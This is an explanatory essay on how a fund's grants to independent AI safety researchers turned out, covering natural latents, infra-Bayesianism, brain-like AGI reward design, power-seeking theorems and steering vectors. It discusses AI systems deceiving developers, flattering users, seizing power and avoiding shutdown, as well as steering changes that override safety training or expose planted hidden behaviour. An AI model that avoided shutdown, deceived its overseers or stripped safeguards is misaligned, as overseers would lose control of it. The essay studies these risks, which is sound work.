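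The weaker version is easier to look for in data, while the stronger one gives better guarantees, so Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that whenever the weaker one exists, the stronger one does too. They offered a $500 prize for a proof in April 2025 and spent most of the next four months on the problem themselves. In August 2025 they posted their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and expected it to be the basis for nearly all their later work on the subject. A step in the proof later turned out to be invalid, and they could not repair it. They posted a new proof in August 2026. The mistake did not affect the September 2025 paper, because its theorems use the stronger definition from the start.

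By then the two had moved on to other questions. In the 2025 plan, Wentworth calls natural latents arguably the only rigorous foothold on the problem so far and says the search for the next one is wide open. The theory still doesn't explain how a mind should represent an abstraction, a gap the critics had pointed out in 2023. It also doesn't explain how to derive high-level laws, such as those governing gases, from low-level ones. A reader who had followed the earlier work doubted that natural latents were much progress, arguing that Wentworth had jumped from a few examples to a general theory and had lumped together things as different as a particular tree and the category "tree".

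A few other people work on the same problem. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the area has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. The closest alternative is Sam Eisenstat's theory, which Demski's *Condensation* (2025) introduces as similar to Wentworth's in goals and methods. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $593,000 for Eisenstat's research programme, more than for Wentworth and Lorell combined. The LTFF also funded a fellowship whose discussions inspired *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post arguing against the hypothesis.

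Testing has progressed much less. At the end of 2024 Wentworth said that the next step was to get from theory to practice, eventually by building a product that users could judge, but the 2025 plan describes mostly exploratory theory. The best evidence on whether different systems learn the same concepts comes from machine learning researchers outside the project. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that modern neural networks are converging on common internal representations, and Wentworth and Lorell cite this in support of their approach. However, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda found in 2023 that networks trained on the same mathematical task learned different representations, even with the same architecture and data order. Both studies compare networks with one another, and neither tests for mediation or redundancy.

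The 2021 grant fell short of its stated purpose, the standard Sempere used to judge the earlier rounds. The LTFF paid for tools to test a hypothesis, and five years later the main result is a theorem about when translation is possible. The grant looks better by Hubinger's standard, since something like tenure is meant to let the researcher change direction.

### What independence helped and what it hurt

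Wentworth needed the freedom to go a long time without a publishable result. Almost six years passed between his first grant and the 2025 paper, and he changed the central definition several times in that period. A doctoral student or junior academic would have found this hard because universities expect a steady flow of papers. A tenured professor could have done it, and $65,000 from the LTFF gave Wentworth, who had no such post, similar freedom at low cost.

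The work suffered from a lack of routine checking. Wentworth twice made plans around a result whose proof turned out to be wrong: the link between redundant information and the simple family of distributions, and the result he claimed to prove in August 2025. Referees miss errors too, but a research group with regular seminars might have found these sooner. It might also have insisted on full proofs earlier, which would have spared Jenner and colleagues from having to reconstruct them. Three outsiders on LessWrong partly made up for this by reviewing his work at greater length and more carefully than most journals do, but only after years of posts.

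Wentworth's lack of experiments is harder to blame on his independence. A laboratory would have given him engineers, computing power and colleagues who wanted to see results, and the 2021 grant could buy little of this. But he also defended doing few experiments as a matter of method, and when he received much larger grants in 2025, he still thought the next advance would come from theory.

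## Vanessa Kosoy and Steven Byrnes: long theoretical programmes

Hubinger, a theorist who already knew Wentworth's work, assessed his application when the LTFF renewed his funding. Few grantmakers could do the same for Vanessa Kosoy, whose work is dense mathematics, or for Steven Byrnes, who bases his ideas about AI on a reading of neuroscience. Kosoy and Byrnes have each followed one programme for at least six years, which is long enough for a theory to mature or for a researcher to drift into questions that matter to nobody else.

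### Who paid

The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) lists $100,000 for Kosoy to work on what she calls the learning-theoretic agenda. A second grant of $100,000, made between January 2022 and April 2023, covered half of her stipend for two years, so her full stipend was probably about $100,000 a year. MIRI paid the other half, which made her only partly independent.

Kosoy later founded a small research group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), with Alexander Appel. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, her undated request on the crowdfunding site Manifund, puts the group's spending over the previous year at about $400,000. The money came from the LTFF, MIRI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the British research agency ARIA and a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and a random draw decides who directs it. Only the MIRI and LTFF money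 went to Kosoy personally. The Manifund request was for a third researcher's salary, and it raised nothing.

Byrnes, a physicist in Boston, was writing about AI safety as a hobby in 2019. The alignment researcher Beth Barnes and a donor lottery run by CEA funded his first full-time year, according to his announcement on LessWrong. Since August 2022, Jed McCaleb and his nonprofit, the Astera Institute, have supported the work, and Byrnes is now a research fellow there. He has had the support of an institution and colleagues for most of his career in the field, so he fits the strict definition of a grant-funded independent researcher only at the start of it.

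### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of agents that would let researchers prove, under clearly stated assumptions, that a method of aligning AI works. Much of this theory concerns learning, since an AI system has to find out what the world is like and what its users want. The strongest guarantees in existing learning theory assume realizability, meaning that the truth is one of the hypotheses the learner started with.

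A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and updates it as evidence comes in. If none of the hypotheses is true, the agent can become confident in a false one and keep acting on it. An AI system in the real world will nearly always face this problem, because the world contains the system itself, along with people and other AI systems that are just as complicated. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the example of two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some known class. The best strategy against everything in that class may lie outside it, and if Alice plays that strategy, Bob's assumption about her is false.

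Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel introduced on LessWrong in August 2020, allows a hypothesis to be incomplete by representing it as a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent does not assign probabilities to the members of the set. It calculates each policy's expected utility under the distribution that is worst for that policy, then picks the policy with the highest result.

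Suppose a farmer must choose between two crops and knows only that the chance of a wet season is either 20% (distribution P) or 70% (distribution Q). The delicate crop earns 10 in a dry season and nothing in a wet one. The hardy crop earns 5 in a dry season and 4 in a wet one.

| Choice | Expected value under P | Expected value under Q | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delicate crop | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 3 |
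| Hardy crop | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8 | 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.3 | 4.3 |

An infra-Bayesian farmer plants the hardy crop, which guarantees an expected 4.3. Choosing at random between the crops would only lower that guarantee. A Bayesian farmer must first decide how likely P is, and will plant the delicate crop if that probability is above about 29%. If there are no grounds for any particular probability, the Bayesian's choice depends on an arbitrary number. But if P is correct, the infra-Bayesian gives up 3.2 of the 8 that the delicate crop would have earned.

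Philosophers and statisticians had used sets of probabilities for decades, and engineers already designed systems for the worst case. Kosoy and Appel's main addition is a way of updating. Suppose an agent has made a plan and then learns that some possibilities did not occur. If it deletes them, a different distribution may become the worst case, and the agent may abandon a plan that it had good reason to adopt. In infra-Bayesianism, each distribution therefore has an extra number, equal to what the agent expected to earn in the possibilities that did not occur. With this number included, the plan keeps the same score under each distribution as before, apart from a rescaling that affects all of them equally, so the agent has no reason to change its plan.

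### What Kosoy and her collaborators have proved

The recent results concern bandits, problems in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options ("arms", after slot machines) without knowing what they pay. In Kosoy's version, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for the chosen arm, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. Let V* be the amount per round that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. The learner's regret over T rounds is

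R = T × V* − the learner's expected total reward.

In 2024 Kosoy proved that for a large class of these problems a learner can keep regret to the order of √T. A hundred times as many rounds then means only about ten times as much regret, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) also covers problems in which actions change the agent's situation. One kind of hypothesis in the paper gives a recommended action for each situation and a minimum for the expected result, but leaves open the effects of all other actions, which an ordinary probabilistic model would have to specify.

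The 2024 theorem left open whether a computer could run such a learner in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case where a computer can. In this case, the arms and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the chosen arm to the average outcome. The learner starts with narrow assumptions about what the adversary might do and plays the arm with the best worst case under them. When the average outcome falls outside those assumptions, the learner widens them just enough to include it.

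A simple form of this method has regret of order T^(2/3), and a refined one achieves √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. No learner can improve on √T, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case with that limit. Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for them unless P = NP. These hardness results are bad news for the wider programme, because the real world is far more complicated than a problem defined by two balls and a few linear equations.

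Low regret is also a weaker result than it may appear, because it compares the learner's payoff with what the true hypothesis guarantees, not with the best the learner could have done against the adversary it actually met. In the crop example, a farmer who averages 4.3 has no regret even if every year is a P year and the delicate crop would have earned 8.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple repeated choices. Given a single distribution instead of a set, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as the theory requires. In another test, it chose between two arms. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities could change every round. The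 agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees a payout probability of at least 0.4, and would have done so even if the first kept paying more. This is sensible if an adversary controls the probabilities but wasteful otherwise. A Bayesian agent that considered all the allowed probabilities equally likely would also have chosen the second arm. The classical agents in the comparison did worse because the experimenters had made each of them certain of one extreme case.

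A test with hidden traps measures the price of caution better. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm occasionally cost 1,000 points.

| Worlds tested | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian who expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian who expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
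| 1% risky | Bayesian who expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in the dangerous worlds as a Bayesian agent that knew how dangerous they were, but its median regret in the safe worlds was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how bad the catastrophe would be and how often it would happen, which the infra-Bayesian agent does not estimate.

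Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem. The agent can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing $1. A predictor puts $10 in the closed box if it expects the agent to leave the open one, and otherwise leaves it empty. With a predictor of accuracy α, taking one box earns 10α dollars on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking one is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly both above and below that threshold. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so the experiment tested how it decides, not whether it can learn.

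### Byrnes's brain-like AI

Kosoy's theorems are meant to apply to agents of any design, whereas Byrnes is preparing for one in particular. He expects someone to work out how the human cortex learns and use that method to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means something like a new intelligent species that could run the world by itself. He also expects nobody will know how to give it good motives.

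Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, centred on the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and builds knowledge and skills within a person's lifetime. The steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. It supplies rewards that make pain bad and eating when hungry good, and through the learning subsystem a person comes to want whatever leads to those rewards. In a brain-like AI, the counterpart of the steering subsystem would be the reward function, the code that scores what happens, and Byrnes wants to know what programmers should write in it.

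Developers usually try something, watch the AI misbehave, switch it off and try again. Byrnes thinks this works only while the AI is too weak to resist or deceive them. Simple rewards also have flaws. An AI that wants people's immediate approval will flatter them, and a very powerful one that wants their eventual approval has a reason to brainwash them.

In 2024 Byrnes published a sketch of how the brain might produce compassion and the wish to follow norms. He spent 2025 trying to apply it to AI, which his *My AGI safety research* (2025) compares to wading through waist-deep mud. By the end of the year he had two candidate plans and serious doubts about both. One was to give the AI a specific desire, such as obeying the law, but the desire might not survive as the AI kept learning and its concepts changed. The other was to give it rewards modelled on human social instincts, but these might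 produce decent behaviour only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives among people of similar power.

Byrnes worked on the social instincts for four months in 2026. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) concentrates on two of them. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. A superintelligence with only this drive could create a world of people strapped to tables and kept on heroin. "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend admires you, and over time it develops into pride in being honest or helpful. Byrnes hopes this pride would restrain the ruthless pursuit of other people's happiness. He would leave out the matching instincts that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to provoke a fight.

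Much of the post is about how this could fail. The AI might care as little about humans as humans care about bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes says he is scrupulous about lying partly because he imagines getting caught, and a superintelligence might never expect to be caught. But people also take pride in how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, even though neither will check on them. Byrnes argues both sides at length without reaching a conclusion.

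Byrnes tentatively favours what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which would take pride in getting things right and keep pressing people who were mistaken. It would help humans work out what to do about superintelligence, without taking over the task itself. He calls this very far from a finished plan. Next he intends to study why people differ in personality. Some are honest and considerate and others are not, and a designer would need to know which innate settings make the difference.

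### Objections to Byrnes

The most damaging objection is that the whole programme may concern a kind of AI that nobody builds, or that arrives too late to matter. In December 2025 Byrnes guessed that systems trained like today's language models would stop improving before they reached AGI as he defines it. Language models kept improving quickly through 2026, which makes his guess look less likely but doesn't refute it. *My research agenda and work*, another alignment researcher's statement of plans, is based on a bet that the first AI able to take over will be a language model with added systems for continual learning and self-management. It treats Byrnes's scenario as a possible alternative.

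A reader of Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) suggested that, because language models learn largely by imitating people, training on long human tasks might teach an AI to invent things without making it ruthless. Nobody would then need to reverse-engineer social instincts. Byrnes's answer is the title of a later post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. If he is right, imitation can give an AI human habits but not the ability to keep learning for years without help, and an AI with that ability would need some other source of good motives.

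Another commenter disputed the assumption that an AI with bad values would try to seize power, arguing that a sufficiently risk-averse AI would cooperate with humans as long as cooperation was more likely to succeed than rebellion. This might hold for an AI that humans could still defeat, but Byrnes is mainly concerned with an AI too powerful for humans to defeat.

### Judging work that few can read

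Habryka approved both of Kosoy's LTFF grants without fully understanding the agenda, but in 2020 he called hers the grant he was most excited about in that round. He had strongly positive references from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and a few independent researchers. Nearly all of them thought the direction worth pursuing, though not all thought it the most promising. He also knew her criticisms of other people's work and her research on subjects he could follow, including quantilization, a proposal to limit how hard an AI system optimises by having it choose at random among fairly good actions.

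By the second grant he sounded less sure. He called his model of the quality of Kosoy's work "primarily indirect" and had found nobody who could explain the work to him simply. Bergal and colleagues report that he guessed it would expose mistaken assumptions about machine intelligence, but said he did not much trust the guess because he was relying so heavily on others. Renewal was the fund's main check on results, and here it rested on much the same kind of evidence as the first grant.

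References like these are some evidence of a researcher's ability but little evidence that her research direction is promising. Someone who spots errors in other people's arguments is probably not confused about her own, but she may still have chosen an unproductive problem. The referees also came from a small community. MIRI researchers vouched for Kosoy in 2020, and MIRI later paid half her stipend, so some of the apparent agreement had a single source, although MIRI's decision to spend its own money is stronger evidence than praise alone. Habryka had better evidence about Alex Turner, whose results he could read. He had doubted Turner's research directions too, but the results persuaded him that he had been at least partly wrong.

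The LTFF could have bought better evidence on Kosoy's work. At $150 an hour, a week of a learning theorist's time would have cost $6,000, or 6% of one of her grants. The theorist could have told the fund whether the definitions were coherent, the proofs correct and the problems new. Field-wide surveys are no substitute for that kind of review. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* says that its compilers are not specialists in almost any of the work they cover and spent about two hours on each entry.

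Collaborators can catch mistakes that a grantmaker would miss. Byrnes's colleague Seth Herd found an error in a draft of his 2025 posts on social drives that led to a complete rethink, and a reader's persistent questions prompted another post. This feedback matters because Byrnes has no journal referees. He wrote in a Manifund comment that he sometimes considers journals but always decides against them, and that his best feedback comes from discussion on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Astera does not allow its time or money to go towards journal publications. But people who choose to work with a theorist usually already accept the theorist's premises, so they are better at finding a faulty step than at asking whether the project is worthwhile.

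Kosoy's theory now has stronger evidence behind it, because strangers have used it. Fifteen people, most of them at universities, turned her definitions into a working program. They did so through SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, so they were already interested in the subject. Contact with specialists outside alignment is rarer. Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) thanks the learning theorist Shay Moran for suggesting lines of attack. Her bandit results also connect to established mathematics, and any expert in the area can check them. This evidence makes it unlikely that the theory makes sense only to its inventors, but most of it arrived years after the LTFF had to make its funding decisions.

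Byrnes has a much larger audience. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a magazine essay, calls his account of the brain a remarkable synthesis, and he turned his introductory posts into a 200-page document because people wanted to cite them. Popularity is a poor guide to which parts of the work are sound, because readers favour posts that they can follow and that concern the systems they use. On a list of posts by Byrnes, the July 2026 notes, his most direct attempt at the central problem, have 74 points, while a six-minute post about language models from the following month has 382.

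A lack of uptake is also hard to interpret. Byrnes's *Tales of rebellion against externally opaque meritocracies* (August 2026) discusses groups whose work outsiders cannot judge. One commenter had found that most researchers elsewhere had never heard of the mathematical study of agents, rather than dismissing it as groupthink. The commenter suggested that such groups publish plain explanations of their work, their reasons for rejecting other approaches and the points on which their own members disagree. Habryka looked for such an explanation of Kosoy's agenda and did not find one.

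None of these checks can establish that a programme will help with alignment. Byrnes considered asking a brain-like AI to finish Kosoy's plan for aligned superintelligence, but decided that this would not work as a separate strategy. He wrote that nobody has a list of well-defined mathematical problems whose solution would lead to aligned AI, so the AI would need the judgment to choose the problems as well as the skill to solve them. Kosoy could therefore prove many correct theorems without getting closer to her goal.

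Byrnes's work is easier to read but harder to check. He finds neuroscience more satisfying than alignment because its questions certainly have answers and experimenters have already gathered plenty of evidence on them. A laboratory experiment could disprove his claims about the hypothalamus next year, but nobody can properly test his reward functions until someone builds the kind of AI they are meant for. If he is right about the danger, there may then be only months to get them correct.

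## Alex Turner: from power-seeking theorems to steering vectors

Turner spent almost five years on theory, then switched in January 2023 to experiments that anyone with a small language model could repeat. Outsiders have therefore been able to test his work in a way they could not test Kosoy's or Byrnes's. His funding is harder to classify because a university or a research fellowship supported him for much of that time.

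### The grants

| Year | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Limiting an AI system's side effects | $30,000 |
| 2020 | When and why AI designs seek power over their environment | $30,000 |
| 2021 | Formalising the problem of avoiding side effects | $30,000 |
| 2022 | Supplement to a 12-month research fellowship | $31,500 |
| 2023 | Steering vectors, for a team led by Turner | $115,411 |
| 2023 | One-year stipend for shard theory and interpretability | $220,000 |

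The grants total $236,911 without the last one and $456,911 with it. It is unclear how much of the last grant, for $220,000, Turner received. In mid-2023 Bergal and colleagues described it as approved but not yet paid. *Alexander Turner*, a page by the same grantmakers for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, dates the award to January 2023 and credits it with one paper, so the LTFF probably paid at least part of the money. It may not have paid all of it, because Turner took a salaried job in November 2023.

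Turner was a doctoral student during the first three grants. AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research that the LTFF also funded, introduced him as a graduate student at Oregon State University advised by Prasad Tadepalli. The 2022 grant topped up a fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Turner best fits the definition of a grant-funded independent researcher in 2023, when he received the two largest grants, both for research he had chosen himself.

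### From side effects to power

A robot told to clean a room quickly might break a vase because nobody told it not to. Earlier proposals for preventing this measured how much the robot changed the world. Turner proposed measuring and penalising changes in the robot's own ability to achieve other goals. For example, pushing a crate into a corner where nobody can get it out permanently removes options.

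Turner called the method attainable utility preservation. It worked in tiny grid worlds, and in 2020 he showed it also worked in a larger, more chaotic simulation, where the AI had to destroy red dots without disturbing fragile green patterns, even though its reward did not depend on them.

Turner now thinks the problem is less pressing. In October 2024 he wrote on his website, TurnTrout, that the work had not yet mattered for advanced AI. He had expected robots to be trained from scratch by trial and error. But a robot built on a language model would probably understand that its owner wanted the vases left intact and, if asked to, might check before doing anything drastic.

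Turner's best-known theory also started from the idea of an ability to achieve many goals. Writers on AI risk had long argued that an intelligent system would try to gain resources and avoid being switched off whatever its final goal, because both help with almost any goal. Critics of this instrumental convergence thesis replied that it projected human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a precise version of the thesis.

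### What the theorems prove

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, which are simple mathematical models of an agent and its surroundings. The agent is in one of a finite number of states, and its actions move it between them. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy yields the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1.

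Turner and his co-authors define the power of a state s as the average, over many reward functions R, of how well the agent could do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can collect under R when it starts in s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent had no control over being there. The factor in front keeps the result finite when the agent cares a lot about the distant future.

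Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever. If that state's reward is x, its future rewards are worth γx / (1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor in front gives x. The average of x is 1/2, so the state's power is 1/2. If an agent can instead either stay in its current state forever or move to a second state and stay there, it picks the state with the larger reward. The larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3, so the agent's current state has more power than the switched-off state.

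The proof uses symmetry to show that seeking power is optimal for most goals. Suppose the agent can go left, where it ends up in state A, or right, where it can choose between B and C. It stays in its final state for ever, and its goal is to maximise its long-run average reward. If the three states have different rewards, they can be ranked from best to worst in six ways: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. Going left is optimal only for ABC and ACB, so going right is optimal in four cases out of six, or two thirds.

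This result can be shown without listing every case. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of A and B makes right better. Swapping A and C does too, so each reward function that favours left has two rearranged versions that favour right. With n final states on the right and one on the left, n/(n + 1) of the orderings favour right. If left means being switched off and right leads to 99 final states, 99% of the orderings favour staying on. An agent that cared only about its next step would have no such tendency, because each direction leads to one next state.

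The proof holds in many environments where someone can switch the agent off, but it requires the symmetry. In an example from Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. More power usually helps, but an agent may have to take a detour to get it.

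### Why the theorems reveal little about trained systems

"Most reward functions" here means most of the ways of rearranging the rewards, not most of the reward functions that developers are likely to choose. If a developer rewards only state A in the example, the optimal agent goes left every time, and the theorem is still true.

The theorems also describe optimal policies, which training rarely produces. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this and expected later work to extend the theory to systems that learn. A 2022 follow-up partly did so by replacing optimality with a broader condition on how an agent makes decisions.

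Turner's later, more basic objection is that the papers treat reward as the agent's goal, when in training it is a signal the algorithm uses to adjust the network. The finished system may pursue something that was merely correlated with reward during training, or it may have no single goal at all. In October 2024 Turner was proud of the 281 theorems in his thesis but wrote, "Sometimes I fantasize about retracting Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power". He worried that the paper misled people into thinking optimal policies were a practical guide to how trained systems would behave.

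Turner has since rejected this general style of argument. In a LessWrong comment, he wrote that counting arguments are invalid unless they account for the neural network prior, meaning the kinds of network that training tends to produce. By analogy, most possible arrangements of pixels look like static, but this is no reason to expect a camera to produce static.

Another LessWrong user thought the counting argument was still worth making. The user argued that if most programs capable of some very hard task would also kill humanity, that would be a compelling first point in a discussion of AI risk. In the user's view, it would be a weak reply to say that some other way of picking programs might avoid the problem. Turner answered that nobody can attribute the danger to the space of programs itself, because "most" depends on how people generate the programs. He is right that the count alone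 doesn't settle the matter, but his reply doesn't show that training favours safe programs, which is also an empirical question.

The theorems are an answer to critics who called power-seeking a human projection, since the proofs don't depend on any assumptions about human instincts. The theorems are much weaker evidence about language models. Habryka regretted the papers' formal academic style because it had repeatedly led readers to overinterpret them, and he believed Turner regretted it too.

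### Shard theory and the maze

In early 2022 Turner and Quintin Pope began to develop shard theory, a different account of the values that trained systems acquire. According to the theory, training produces many separate influences on behaviour, called shards, each activated in certain situations. Turner's example is a person who cares more about a friend when the friend is in sight, because the person mostly learned to care when the friend was present and seeing the friend activates the habit. On this view, an AI system does not need perfect values, as long as the shards that favour human welfare are strong enough.

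In 2024 Turner still considered the theory broadly correct, but wished he had called it a "frame" and stated its claims more precisely. He and Pope spent so long explaining the basic intuitions that they never got far into the more interesting parts. By the end of 2022 he was tired of arguing on LessWrong. Andrew Critch, a co-author of the power-seeking paper, advised him to do something others did not know how to do, then explain the theory when they asked how he had done it.

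Turner and a team from MATS, where he was a mentor, studied a neural network that steers a simulated mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. Shard theory suggested that the network would have several goals that depended on the situation, and the team looked for these goals inside it.

About halfway through the network, the team found a channel whose activations correspond to places in the maze. When they set one of these activations to +5.5, the mouse often went to the matching place, without the team retraining the network or moving the cheese. They also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it. Normally the network divided its probability between moving towards the cheese and towards the right-hand side of the maze. After the team subtracted the cheese vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and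 went right.

The result fits shard theory, but a network could contain competing influences even if the rest of the theory were wrong. The technique proved more important than the theory. Turner had seen the cheese vector work in only a few mazes when he wrote that there was a 60% chance the same method would be a big deal for language models.

### Activation addition

The team then tried the method on GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. The model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a series of layers. Each token has a list of 1,600 numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer takes this list as input and adds to the numbers in it.

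*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) sets out the procedure, which the team called activation addition, or ActAdd:

1. Choose two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate".
2. Run the model on each and record the activations at the same layer. Call them h₊ and h₋.
3. Subtract one from the other and multiply the result by a number c, which sets the strength. This gives the steering vector, c × (h₊ − h₋).
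4. Give the model the text it is meant to continue, add the steering vector to the activations entering that layer, and let the later layers run as usual.

A made-up example with three numbers instead of 1,600 shows the reason for subtracting. Suppose "Love" produces (2, 1, −1) and "Hate" produces (−1, 1, 0). The difference is (3, 0, −1), and with c = 2 the steering vector is (6, 0, −2). If the user's text produces (1, 4, 2), the next layer receives (7, 4, 0). The middle number stays at 4 because "Love" and "Hate" both have 1 in that position. Subtraction removes much of what the prompts have in common, such as being single English words, and leaves what distinguishes love from hate.

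The team chose c and the layer by trial and error, and the middle layers worked best. The method needs only one pair of prompts and no training, so a researcher can try a new idea in minutes. Nishant Subramani and colleagues, whom Turner credits with the term "steering vector", had come close in 2022, when they used optimisation to find vectors that made a model produce particular sentences. The new method was simpler and let people control broad qualities such as sentiment and topic.

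The team later ran larger tests on other models, including OPT and LLaMA-3. They reported the best results at the time for turning negative text positive and making text less toxic, with little loss of performance on unrelated tasks. These results are stronger evidence that steering is useful than a few striking examples from GPT-2-XL, because the tests also measured whether steering made the models worse at other tasks.

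### From forum posts to papers

The team first published the maze and GPT-2-XL results as posts on LessWrong. The LTFF then gave Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 to turn the posts into academic papers with the help of outside writers. FAR AI, a research nonprofit, administered the grant. Including the $115,411 for the team, the LTFF spent about $155,000 directly on this work, not counting any of Turner's stipend.

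The fund managers thought the research was good and that criticism from academics would make the field more rigorous. They also hoped to find a cheap way to turn good posts into papers without senior alignment researchers having to spend time on academic conventions. The main argument against the grant was that better control of language models makes them more commercially useful, which could speed up AI development. Zhang and colleagues write that the managers often found this trade-off hard to judge. Zhang guessed that they had made the right decision.

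The $40,000 grant led to two preprints, neither of which a conference or journal had published by spring 2024. In a follow-up by another of Turner's MATS groups, Nina Rimsky, Turner and four colleagues steered Meta's Llama 2 with vectors averaged over many pairs of examples, which makes the result depend less on the wording of any one pair. Their paper appeared in August 2024 in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting, a leading conference on language processing, within about 18 months of the first maze experiments.

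### Later use and tests

Turner counts dozens of follow-up papers from 2023 and 2024 alone. In May 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified one of its internal features. Turner saw this as confirmation of his 2023 prediction.

Other researchers changed how they intervened or what type of model they steered. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates the activations instead of adding to them. *SteerVLM* (2025) applies steering to models that handle images as well as text, and *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) aims for better control from smaller interventions. Researchers have also used steering vectors to explain other results, such as subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits by training on its outputs, even when those outputs seem unrelated to the traits. Arthur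 Conmy, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, lists a 2026 paper on this with Neel Nanda and others, called *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*.

MATS's *Alex Turner* lists a further project, from early 2024, that used vectors to look for behaviour nobody had specified in advance. The researchers trained a small change to an early layer to alter the later activations as much as possible, rather than choosing two prompts, and then read what the model wrote. With a single prompt, they found changes that overrode a model's safety training and others that revealed hidden behaviour someone had planted in it. This could help a developer find problems before releasing a model, but the same changes would also help anyone remove the safeguards from a model whose weights they could download.

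Steering vectors performed badly in some tests. At Google DeepMind, Turner and Mark Kurzeja tried and failed to use them to raise the benchmark scores of Gemini, Google's main language model. Daniel Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that a steering vector's effect varied greatly from one input to another, and that for some behaviours it often pushed the model in the wrong direction. An average improvement can hide such failures, which would matter a great deal to a developer relying on steering as a safeguard.

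In later work at Google DeepMind, Turner's team trained language models to have the same activations with and without the irrelevant part of a prompt. For instance, if a question about 2 + 2 begins with the remark that an expert usually picks the wrong answer, the activations should match those for the plain question. The team did this because models often agree with whatever a user seems to believe, and some comply with a forbidden request when the user wraps it in special text. This method and a similar one that compares outputs made models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash more robust. Unlike steering, training on activations changes the model permanently, so nobody has to choose a vector each time the model runs.

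The many follow-up papers are good evidence that Turner's team gave other researchers a useful tool. They are much weaker evidence that steering makes deployed systems safer, because that would require the method to work reliably on inputs its designers had not seen.

### Why Habryka funded work he doubted

Habryka assessed the later grants and disagreed strongly with most of the directions Turner chose. He had not been excited by the power-seeking theory and was not very excited by shard theory. He still considered the grants to Turner "probably among the best grants the LTFF has made in recent years".

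Habryka's main reason was that Turner did high-quality work in each direction and got more insight from it than Habryka expected. Habryka thought it was more important to reward someone who showed him he had been at least partly wrong than someone whose results he could predict. He preferred the steering work, which he called an obvious thing to try that might help, and wanted the field to do much more of it.

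Work can surprise a funder without being useful, which weakens the argument. Turner came to share some of the doubts about the power-seeking papers, so Habryka's original scepticism about that direction was not simply a mistake. But steering vectors, the result that other researchers have used most, came out of a search for shards in a maze-solving network. A fund that had to agree with the direction would probably not have paid for that search. Choosing the researcher rather than the plan worked better here, although the LTFF was not Turner's only backer. MATS supplied his collaborators, and his university and Berkeley had supported him through most of the theoretical work.

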